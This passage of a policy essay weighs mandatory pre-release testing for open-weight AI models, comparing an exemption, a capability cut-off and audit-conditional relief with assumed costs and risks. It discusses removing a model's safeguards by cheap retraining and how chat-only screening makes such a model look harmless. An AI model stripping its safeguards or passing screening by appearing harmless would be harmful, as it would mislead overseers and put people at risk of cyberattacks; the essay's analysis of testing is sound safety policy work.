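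Defenders of testing reply that a capability threshold would exempt most developers. In 2024, NTIA, a US government agency, recommended criteria to identify which models need testing before their weights become widely available. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would use training volume and capability to determine which models need mandatory review. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists worst-case testing, including deliberate retraining for harm, among the priorities before an open release (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

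The reply is convincing about how few models a threshold would cover, since the median model downloaded from Hugging Face is far too small for any sensible threshold to include. It is less convincing about research, because the few models above the threshold are the ones safety researchers most want to study, and losing one of them could matter more than losing thousands of small ones.

Some of that loss is avoidable. Vetted researchers could work with the weights during the testing period, as in a staged release. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes making leading companies publish small models resembling their large ones, which researchers could also study. Results on a small model may not carry over to a large one, especially for capabilities that only the large one has.

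Developers also need to know where the threshold is. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the American review framework was still unpublished and its coverage unclear. Telling small developers that the rule probably doesn't apply to them offers little reassurance if they cannot read it.

Another objection is that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards after release. MacCarthy answers that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, which is true but doesn't make testing an open model any more useful. A better answer, suggested by the Inkling tests, is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves before release and measure how dangerous the model is without them. If it is too dangerous, the developer can still decide not to publish it.

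### One model under three rules

Suppose a laboratory with 80 staff has trained a model using 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and plans to publish the weights. The model refuses to help with cyberattacks in conversation, but there is a 10% chance that some cheap retraining would make it dangerously good at them. The laboratory doesn't know whether it would.

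Suppose also that two specialists need six weeks to audit the model. Their 480 hours cost $96,000 at $200 an hour, and computing adds $54,000, for a total of $150,000. They have a 60% chance of detecting a dangerous model, in which case the laboratory withholds the weights until it has fixed the problem. A quick screening test costs $10,000 and correctly places 70% of dangerous models above the capability cut-off. These figures are assumptions that allow the three rules to be compared.

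| | Unconditional exemption | Capability cut-off | Relief conditional on an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work required before release | None | Screening, then an audit if the model is above the cut-off | An audit |
| Cost to the laboratory | $0 | $10,000 or $160,000 | $150,000 |
| Chance of releasing a dangerous model | 10% | 5.8% | 4% |

Under the unconditional exemption, the laboratory publishes the model's weights immediately. A government institute or security company may retrain the model and expose the danger within weeks, if the model is prominent enough to interest them. Their warning helps defenders and improves the next version, but the 10% doesn't change, because the weights are already public.

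A cut-off based only on training compute would have the same result, since this model falls below 10^25 operations. A cut-off based on capability works better if the screening includes retraining the model. If testers only converse with the model, it will refuse dangerous requests and appear harmless. The laboratory also has a reason to test less thoroughly, because a score just below the cut-off saves it $150,000. Someone else should therefore run the screening, or at least be able to repeat it.

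With conditional relief, a laboratory chooses between an audit and the ordinary duties, and it will choose the audit only if the relief is worth more than $150,000. The EU's current exemption for general-purpose models mostly lifts paperwork, so a laboratory might well prefer to write the documentation and skip the audit. In the United States, the review is voluntary and reportedly excludes open models, so there is no duty to relax. Lawmakers who want this design would first have to impose a safety obligation substantial enough that developers would accept an audit to reduce it.

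For the laboratory's model, the audit lowers the chance of a dangerous release by six percentage points, so it is worth its price if such a release would cause more than $2.5 million in harm on average. For a small model with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the harm would have to exceed $250 million. A rule could therefore screen models first and require the audit only above a cut-off, set fairly low because screening underrates some dangerous models. Such a rule would exempt a student's model but probably still cover the laboratory's.
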